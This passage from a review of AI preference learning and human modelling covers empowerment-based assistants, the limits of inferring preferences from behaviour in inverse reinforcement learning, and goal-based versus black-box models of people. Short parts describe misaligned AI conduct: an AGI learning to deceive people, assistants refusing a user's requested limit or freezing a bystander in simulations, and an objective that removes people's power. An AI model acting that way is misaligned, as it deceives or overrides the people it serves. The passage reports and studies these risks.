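Shah also doubted the protection would last. A scientific AGI slightly more capable than people might be safe because it knew too little about them to deceive them. A far more capable one that wanted resources would have a reason to study people, and it could learn quickly. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which people teach a system to break hard problems into easier ones, was over a hundred times more likely to work than Garrabrant's approach. Garrabrant didn't claim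 his approach was likely to succeed, but he wanted researchers to explore both because their risks differ and neither satisfied him.

### Helping people without guessing their goals

A milder proposal lets an AI system observe people and help them, but doesn't require it to work out what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens. For a person in state s it is

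E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that results. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions would tell an observer about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

In one of their examples, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal guesses B and opens only that door. If we count only the rooms behind the doors, the person can reach one room, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

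Du's team compared goal inference with empowerment on a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant's list of two possible goals included the right one, goal inference succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing from the list, the person succeeded only 55% of the time. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

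Twenty people also played Lunar Lander, a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft while sharing control with an assistant that couldn't see the landing site. The assistant was always rewarded for landing in the right place. Players succeeded 33% of the time when its reward also included a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing the craft from landing.

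Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version that depends on what people actually do rather than on everything they could do. Their assistant earns

log [P(future | state, person's action) / P(future | state)]

and adds this up over time, giving less weight to later steps. Suppose soup has a 40% chance of getting made, and a cook's decision to pick up an onion raises this to 80%. The assistant earns log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the soup would get made whatever the cook did, it earns nothing.

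They proved that over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, and real goals are not. In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 69 with one that moved at random. The new method clearly helped, but comparing it with an assistant that did worse than random movement is a weak test of whether inferring goals works. They did not test the method with real people.

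### A predictor returns

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. If the next few words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write them and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. During training, the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold.

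Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.77 and then 0.23, so the assistant writes three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to one limited to short suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but the programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of the code they had accepted. The tasks were all competitive programming problems, and everyday software may have fewer obvious stopping points.

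This assistant never infers what the programmer is trying to build, but its training depends on a language model that predicts what people will type, so it contains a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition. It also treats predictable choices as not worth leaving to the person. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that take any action they can predict the user would take. Such an assistant would play clips for the late-night viewer every evening, as would one that always acted on its most likely forecast.

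A version that counted reachable outcomes would keep both the clips and the lecture on her home page. But if she asked it to block clips after 11 pm, it would have a reason to refuse, because a block removes options. Myers and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a family who decide to have a child. The child limits where they can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one. Myers and colleagues also warn that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a system that takes power away from a chosen person, so leaving out people's goals doesn't remove that danger.

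*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, avoids the problem with commitments by using a definition of empowerment centred on acting in line with one's own values. Under this definition, the viewer's block could increase her empowerment, but an assistant would need some account of her values to know whether it was empowering her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by measuring people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without estimating which goals they have.

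The case for avoiding goal inference would be weaker if the inference were better. In a robotics experiment reported in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred an assistant that inferred their goals well to two other assistants and to controlling the robot without help. Users complained that one of the other assistants "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Du's grid results fit this pattern, since inference was faster whenever the list of goals was short and correct.

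### Other people in the room

An assistant that gives its user more options may leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander on small simulated grids and counted how often the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly moving assistant would have. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

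| What the assistant could do | When it maximised the user's empowerment | When it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ clearly only in the last two rows. Yang and her co-authors suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so because its calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If they are right, even the empowerment assistant benefited from a crude model of another person.

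Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped in 52% of the layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. Someone has to decide how much weight each person should get, because the empowerment formula doesn't specify it.

These experiments also treat people's abilities as fixed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people's skills change as they come to rely on AI. A programmer who never writes routine code may become worse at judging it, and a measure based on the programmer's current ability would miss that decline.

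### Models that learn from human writing

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant judged that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Today's leading models learn to predict human text, which teaches them a great deal about people, and RLHF adds information about what people approve of. Keeping human models out has therefore lost most of its practical relevance as a design for general-purpose assistants, unless developers find a way to remove this knowledge or train equally capable models without it.

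Keeping models of people out of AI systems remains practical for narrower scientific work. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't need information about which answer people would prefer. He also supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

The argument about audits applies even to models that know a lot about people, and it gives developers a reason to look for checks that don't depend on approval. If a language model writes a mathematical proof, a proof-checking program can test each step, however persuasive the model's explanation is. For work that only people can judge, developers can keep some reviewers' ratings out of training. This helps less than a proof checker, because a model that has read widely will still have learned what reviewers tend to like.

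Developers can also keep information about a particular person out of a system. A video service could use a language model to describe its videos and store nothing about the late-night viewer. The model might still have learned from its training text that tired people are easily tempted, but it would have no record of when she gives in. She would also have to tell it each time that she prefers lectures.

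## Whether preferences can be recovered from behaviour

A service that records the late-night viewer's choices for years can measure very precisely how often she picks clips. Theorems from machine learning and economics show that her choices alone are not enough to work out what she wants. That also requires an assumption about how her wants turn into actions, and her choices can't confirm that assumption.

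### Why even rational choices are ambiguous

The easiest case is a person who follows Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, observed by a system that knows this. Her choices then reveal how far apart the options are in value:

log(P(clips) / P(lecture)) = Q(clips) − Q(lecture)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and Q, the total value of an option, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The viewer picks clips 80% of the time, so the difference is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

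The formula doesn't give the level of either value. They could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. This does no harm, because adding the same amount to every option never changes a choice. But the formula also leaves open how much of the 1.39 comes from tonight and how much from later. Suppose that clips leave the viewer tired the next morning, that the lecture doesn't, and that her discount factor γ is 0.9. Two accounts of her wants fit equally well:

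- She doesn't mind being tired, and clips are worth 1.39 more than the lecture tonight.
- Clips are worth 3.19 more than the lecture tonight, but a tired morning costs her 2. The total difference is 3.19 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.39.

The general rule is called potential shaping. Take any reward function r and any function h that assigns a number to each state. The altered reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

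produces exactly the same behaviour as r. Whatever the rule adds for reaching a state, it takes away again when the person acts there. In the example, h is 2 for a tired morning and 0 for every other state.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem in IRL and in the economic models that infer preferences from a series of choices. It counts 11 unknown numbers in a problem with two states and two actions, covering the person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about how actions change the state. Behaviour supplies only two numbers, one choice probability for each state. Even if the discount factor and beliefs are known, there are four rewards to find, which is two more unknowns than the data can settle, or one for each state. Potential shaping accounts for this gap, since the potential function h has one value for each state.

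When Ng and Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000, they acknowledged that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

Economists often fill the gap by assuming that they know the value of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a model of people who read serialised fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) set the value of giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong rewards. Rawat and Rust show that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability fits anyone's behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is little evidence that the rewards are right. For the viewer, this formula gives −0.22 for clips and −1.61 for the lecture, and the difference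 of 1.39 matches the viewer's behaviour.

### When the planner is unknown as well

So far the system has known how the person's wants produce her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. Their first theorem says that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

p(R) = π

The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward and always outputs π. The viewer's record is therefore compatible with every possible reward function, including one under which she hates both clips and lectures.

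An assistant can't make up for this ignorance by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores what the person wants. Machine learning researchers usually rely on this principle to get around theorems of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann built three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward.

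To see how they work, imagine a more predictable viewer who always picks clips after 11 pm and always picks the lecture before then. These planner–reward pairs all reproduce her behaviour:

- **She wants nothing.** Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner simply outputs her habits.
- **She wants to do exactly what she does.** Clips after 11 pm and lectures before 11 pm have a reward of 1, and everything else has 0. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
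- **She hates exactly what she does.** The same actions have a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd pair needs only a program that describes her habits and a few extra instructions. Suppose the shortest program for her habits takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50. No correct explanation can be much shorter than 10,000 bits, because running its planner on its reward reproduces her habits. A 9,000-bit explanation would give a program for her habits of little more than 9,000 bits, which contradicts the assumption that the shortest takes 10,000. At 10,050 bits, the absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

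Favouring simple explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out one that gets a person's preferences backwards. A sensible explanation might be that she prefers lectures, but tiredness gets in the way. Another explanation reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back before doing anything else. This produces the same behaviour with a barely longer program, but it implies that she most wants what she really most wants to avoid.

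Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of opposite motives that lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which beats almost any hand he could hold, but he is betting as if he has four of a kind. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could see her reasoning might find out whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would still have to work out what each part of it represented.

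The theorem does not hold for every programming language. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. The result holds for languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help identify the correct explanation.

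They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a system that selects for simplicity will favour absurd explanations over sensible ones, and even if it's wrong, the system still has no basis for choosing the sensible one.

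People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an understandable mistake, which they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a system that infers preferences will also need some.

### Three viewers with the same record

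The viewer's 80% rate shows the problem in its simplest form. If we treat each evening as a separate choice and ignore the next morning, then with β = 1 she picks clips 80% of the time whenever their value plus the impulse towards them exceeds the value of the lecture by 1.39. Infinitely many combinations of value and impulse meet this condition, and the table shows three of them.

| Viewer | Value of clips minus value of lecture | Impulse towards clips | Picks clips now | Picks clips if a delay removes the impulse |
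|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| Impulsive | −1 | 2.39 | 80% | 27% |

The contented viewer is rational and enjoys ending the day with clips, while the impulsive viewer would be better off with the lecture. Observing more evenings of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more accurate but would not favour any of the three.

The last column suggests a test in which the service asks her in the afternoon, when clips are less tempting, to choose that evening's video. The test wouldn't need many evenings. If she chose in advance for ten evenings and picked clips for three of them, the odds would shift by a factor of about 330 towards the impulsive viewer over the contented one.

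But the test assumes that the delay removes the whole impulse and changes nothing else. Perhaps the viewer is contented and, in the afternoon, doesn't foresee how worn out she will be by 11 pm. She would then pick the lecture in advance and regret it, so the afternoon choice would be the mistake. Or the impulse might survive the delay, and she would still pick clips 80% of the time. The test therefore relies on a theory of how delay affects people, which can't come from her viewing record. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because her advance choices only add situations to the policy that an explanation has to fit.

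### When the ambiguity does harm

Many reward functions can fit a person's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate worked out when this ambiguity is harmless. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the system correctly models them that way, and the data are unlimited, then every reward function that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. The system can then use any of them, as long as it stays in the environment where it learned the reward.

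This result depends on the person making some mistakes. If a viewer picked clips every night, we could infer that she values them more than the lecture, but not whether the difference was 0.01 or 100. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a trivial case, optimal behaviour isn't enough to determine how a person ranks policies. Random mistakes help because people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

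IRL can therefore work well when the setting stays the same. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The system used those preferences on roads much like the ones where it had learned them.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In the viewer example, the two accounts of her mornings lead to different predictions if the service stops playing clips at midnight, so that they no longer leave her tired. If she never minded being tired, she will still pick clips 80% of the time. If she valued a tired morning at −2, nothing will now offset the 3.19, and she will pick them 96% of the time. We can't tell which will happen from her earlier record.

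Skalse and Abate prove that the change needn't be large. After any change in the environment's transition probabilities, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour always include some that are as different from each other as a reward and its opposite. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

A third account of the viewer shows how this is possible. Suppose clips give her 901.39 more reward tonight than the lecture, and a tired morning has a reward of −1,000. With γ = 0.9, the total difference is still 901.39 − 900 = 1.39, so this account fits her record too. If an assistant uses the same rewards with γ = 0.91, the difference becomes 901.39 − 910 = −8.61, and it will almost always recommend the lecture.

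The same weakness matters if the system's assumptions are slightly wrong from the start. For the standard behavioural models, Skalse and Abate show that any error about the effects of actions, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Mistakes about the discount factor can also cause very large errors. Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Most IRL methods assume that people discount future rewards by the same factor for each day of delay, but behavioural research suggests they discount the first days more steeply than later ones.

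Some errors are harmless. If a system assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it will infer a difference of 1.39 instead of 0.69, but it will still rank the options correctly. The Boltzmann model can also identify the best action despite a wider range of errors, provided that the person picks that action more often than any other. The impulsive viewer doesn't meet this condition, because she usually picks the option that is worse for her.

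These theorems describe the worst case, which can be far-fetched. Nobody would value avoiding a tired morning at 1,000 and still watch clips four nights out of five for a pleasure worth 901.39. If the designer limits how large rewards can be, the damage shrinks. With a pleasure of 3.19 and a penalty of 2, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.91 moves the total by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors but a more accurate one reduced them. Inference can therefore succeed, but whether it does depends on assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

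### More settings and more people

Watching the same person in different settings can narrow down the possible rewards. On Fridays the viewer can sleep in, so clips don't leave her tired. If she picks them 96% of the time on Fridays and 80% on other nights, the account with a penalty of 2 is correct. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two settings determines a person's rewards up to a constant, as long as actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two settings.

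This works only if the planner is known. The impulsive viewer feels the same impulse on Fridays, so adding Fridays to her record wouldn't distinguish her from the contented viewer. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing a person in more tasks won't necessarily resolve uncertainty about how rational they are.

Another approach combines evidence from people who want the same thing but pursue it with different skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, but makes no assumption about how people err. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

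Suppose three routes to work, A, B and C, have values that add up to 1. One driver always takes A, and we know that A is at most 0.1 worse than the best route. The values can't be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because C would be 0.4 better than A, but they could be 0.6, 0 and 0.4. A second driver always takes B, and we know that B is at most 0.2 worse than the best route. This rules out 0.6, 0 and 0.4 as well, because B would be 0.6 worse than A.

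Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and they give conditions under which the set must shrink. Even if nobody is close to perfect, people's limits can together exclude every reward that would make the best behaviour look bad, provided they fall short in sufficiently varied ways. But the set still contains some useless rewards. For example, if all three routes have a value of one third, neither driver loses anything, so no limit can exclude that reward. Kim and colleagues therefore add further rules for choosing among the rewards that remain.

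The limits have to come from outside the data. A service could treat the viewer's afternoon and late-night choices as if they came from two people who want the same thing. But it would then need to decide which person's choices come closer to what she wants, which is the question it was trying to answer.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

Designers could also try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that make this possible. One is that people are close to Boltzmann-rational, so the program starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it only as far as the behaviour requires. The other is that the rewards for some tasks are known, so the program can learn how people go wrong on those tasks and use that to interpret their behaviour elsewhere.

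Sport provides tasks of the second kind, since players want to win. In work that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a game on their serve and 0 for losing it. Fixing the reward let the researchers infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that the players did not always serve in the best way because their beliefs were distorted.

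The same approach might work for the late-night viewer. Researchers could pay people to answer quiz questions after 11 pm with clips playing beside them, and measure the strength of the impulse to watch by how much money they give up. The service would then have to assume that the impulse is equally strong at home, when the alternative is a lecture, and that the viewer resembles the people in the experiment.

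Rohin Shah and colleagues tested the general idea in 2019. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Learning both at once from the same behaviour is worse, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs of model and reward can again fit the behaviour.

### Changing what people experience

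The methods so far let people act as they normally would. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI system can learn more by changing what happens to them. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. The user learns from experience which option is best, while the system sees only the choices. Some users misperceive the results.

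One type of biased user misreads results at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds with probability μ, and the user perceives a fraction u of its successes and a fraction v of its failures as successes, then it appears to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose clips really satisfy the viewer 40% of the time, but she remembers half of the disappointing ones as good. They will seem to satisfy her 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, so she will behave exactly like an unbiased viewer whose clips really are good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the choices of two such viewers follow the same probabilities, however long the system watches. In simulations, every classifier they trained on the choices was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

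A second type of user has confirmation bias. The more confident these users are in an option, the more of its failures they misread as successes, so they may settle on an inferior option and never leave it. In one simulation, users with this bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose. The system makes an option fail several times in a row and watches what the user does next. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In the simulations, forcing users to keep picking the failing option for 16 rounds brought the two error rates in telling these types apart to about 10% combined. This took 27 rounds when users could choose freely and the system made the option fail only when they picked it, but unbiased users had fewer failures (9.6 on average, compared with 16.1).

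The test can fail for users who misread results at a fixed rate. If a user sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for a success, that user sees forced failures the same way an unbiased user does. In simulation, the test also could not separate the types even after 600 rounds when confirmation bias was weak.

No real person took part in these simulations. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate results. They recommend low-stakes tests with people who have agreed to take part. Their guarantees hold only if the user's bias has the form they assume. A real user who stuck with a failing option might be loyal to it or correctly believe the failures were temporary.

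### People who are still learning what they like

People make some mistakes less often as they gain experience. For example, a person new to a film service may try many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices.

The first case is a person who is learning what she likes, and whose average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. A system can predict that her best option is whatever she picked last, and over time its suggestions will be almost as good as her own choices. But it can't reliably learn how much she values the other options. For example, if thrillers are worth 1 to her, she will eventually watch mostly thrillers, whether comedies are worth 0.9 or 0.1.

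In the other case they consider, the person's estimates converge on the truth but she remains Boltzmann-rational, so she still makes some random slips. The system can then infer from her choices how much she values each option, provided it fixes the sum of the values. If she has watched 800 thrillers and 200 comedies, and the two values must add up to 0, the system assigns 0.69 to thrillers and −0.69 to comedies. Her early experiments matter less as the record grows.

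Abdel Sadek and colleagues thus drop the usual assumption that people already know what they want, but assume instead that they find out over time. The impulsive viewer already knows that she prefers lectures, and her impulse doesn't weaken with more evenings of viewing. A user with the confirmation bias that Biechy's group describes may never find out what he wants. A method that treats mistakes as temporary would eventually record either person's permanent mistake as a preference.

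### Do behaviour predictors avoid the problem?

Predicting the viewer's behaviour doesn't require knowing why she picks clips. If the service only wants to estimate how many clips it will stream tonight, so that it can prepare enough servers, the 0.8 from her record is enough, and none of these theorems affects that estimate.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do matter once the service uses its forecasts to decide what is good for her. As Christiano argued, more accurate forecasts can't show what is good for her, and the theorems hold even for a system that predicts a person perfectly.

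Economists face the same limit. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed little, so past sales provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what car owners want and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If the tax had varied more in the past, a model of behaviour alone might have forecast the sales and emissions, but it could not have shown whether people would be better off, because that depends on what they want. The estimate of what they want depends on the assumption that they choose rationally, given their beliefs.

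A platform that ranks videos by predicted clicks and counts every click as a benefit to the user also assumes that people want to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. The purchases fit equally well with an explanation in which the advertisements left people's wants unchanged but led them to act against those wants.

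The engineers could instead give lectures more weight than clips, which would help the impulsive viewer and annoy the contented one. They couldn't find the right weight by improving the predictor, since its forecast of 0.8 is correct for both women.

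## Which approach predicts better in new situations

The forecast that the late-night viewer will pick clips 80% of the time could go wrong in two ways. The service might redesign the page and offer her three lectures and one clip, a choice she has never faced. Or she might change while the page stays the same, perhaps because she takes a job with early starts.

Computer scientists distinguish covariate shift, a change in the situations people face, from model shift, a change in how people respond to the same situation. Advocates of cognitive models expect these models to predict well on the redesigned page, because the viewer should still want the same things there. Advocates of direct prediction expect a large enough record of past behaviour to contain something similar to the new page.

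### Merging in front of another driver

Swamy and colleagues compared the approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. A human driver approaches from behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who then slows down to make room. Letting the human pass first is safe but slower.

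The "human" was a program that planned five steps ahead, weighing progress against the risk of a collision and other costs. Two of the robot designs chose their own plan u by maximising

R(u, f(u))

where R is the robot's reward and f(u) is the human's predicted response to the plan. The goal-based design took f from its reward-maximising model of the human, and the black-box design took it from its neural network. Both designs began with recordings of the human driving alone.

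At this stage, the two designs made nearly identical forecasts. But the recordings contained no robot for the human to react to, so the network's forecast barely changed when the robot's plan did. Under that forecast, no action by the robot would make the human yield, so the planner let the human pass. The goal-based model included a term for avoiding collisions, which implied that the human would brake for a merging car. The robot using this model could therefore merge in front from the start.

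Swamy's team then added recordings in which the robot drove near the human at a constant speed. The goal-based robot improved, but the black-box robot still never learned to merge in front. Letting it collect data from its own driving didn't help. It never tried the merge, so its data contained no examples of a human making room, and without those examples it didn't learn to try. When the researchers gave it recordings of a robot that already drove well around this human, it earned about as much reward as the goal-based robot but needed about ten times as much data.

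The design with no model of the human needed several orders of magnitude more data and never came close.

The goal-based robot succeeded early on because of a term its designers had chosen. If that term had started with a weight of zero and the recordings had contained no interaction, the robot would have been as stuck as the black box.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

Until then, the simulated human had planned exactly as the goal-based model assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed the human in eight ways. For example, one version had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot did better than the black box when data were scarce. With more data, the black box matched it in most cases but did not outperform it.

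Part of this robustness was luck, because the goal-based model's error happened to offset a limitation of the robot's planner. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and over that distance merging was not worthwhile given how the aggressive driver really behaved. The model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged, which turned out to be the better choice over the whole drive.

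Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models will usually perform better eventually if they get enough data of the right kind. They also warn that a robot's reward is a poor measure of how well it predicts people. In an earlier version of the task, for example, the robot came up behind a human to get them to move over, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan.

Both designs were also trained on the original human and tested on the altered ones without retraining. Some alterations made the human drive more slowly, which should have made merging easier. The goal-based robot used this to its advantage, but the black box's forecasts failed because the inputs were unfamiliar. When an alteration hardly changed how the human drove, both designs still worked well. The test covered a single traffic scene with simulated drivers, so it shows how a goal-based design can help but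 not how often it does.

### Valuing lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, made a similar comparison using real people's choices. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers in experimental economics. Participants gave their certainty equivalents for various lotteries, meaning the guaranteed sum they considered as good as each lottery. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

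The structured models were two standard theories of choice under risk. Expected utility theory, in the version they used, has one number to estimate, which describes how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Cumulative prospect theory gives a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, the value

w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

where v is the subjective value of an amount of money and w is the subjective weight of a probability:

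w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, a 10% chance gets a weight of 21%, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. The theory has four numbers to estimate, two in w and two in v.

The black boxes were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on the lotteries most similar to the new one. When Andrews and his co-authors trained and tested the methods on the same group, both black boxes predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but by a small margin. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

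They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the test group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, prospect theory's scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The forest sometimes transferred just as well, but its largest errors were much larger than prospect theory's.

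The black boxes did worse only when the lotteries changed. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used the same 27 lotteries in almost every country, and among those groups the methods' transfer errors were indistinguishable. People in different countries valued the same lotteries differently, but this hurt every method equally. The forest's flexibility might lead it to learn quirks of one group that don't apply to another, but that doesn't seem to explain why it did worse.

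An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose a method has seen one fact, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this by giving x dollars a utility of x^0.58. For a new lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, it calculates

0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58 = 3.99

which is the utility of just under $11. A decision tree can also fit the original fact, by predicting $3 for everything. If people value the new lottery at $11, the theory is almost exactly right and the tree is wrong by $8. But if a second group values the original lottery at $4, both methods predict $3 and are equally wrong.

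In three of the groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. Transfers from these groups were the worst, because data from any one of them contained no evidence of how people respond to different prizes. In those cases, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times elsewhere. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap between the two methods.

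A black-box model can learn the structure of people's choices without having it built in, if the data are varied enough. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 risky choice problems. The network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed, and it learned the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory from the data.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

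Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to experimental psychology as a whole. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and trained it further on 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote every experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and each response and its result. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than cognitive models designed for particular tasks. Binz's team reported that it also predicted better than the original Llama on tasks outside its training data.

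*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on tasks very different from that training. The tasks came from nine earlier studies in which programmers read code and then, for example, worked out what it would print or rated how readable it was. On the −log p scale, Centaur's average penalty was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 20% and 16% for the exact answer a programmer gave. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies, but the overall effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

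Lehmen's team removed parts of the text to find out where Centaur's advantage came from. Llama's predictions worsened more than Centaur's without a programmer's earlier answers, but less without the code or the task description. Centaur therefore seems to rely more on the task and less on habits in a person's answers. But its lead grew sharply when the researchers removed all three. They suggest that Centaur had learned from psychology experiments to expect one-character answers, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with the format.

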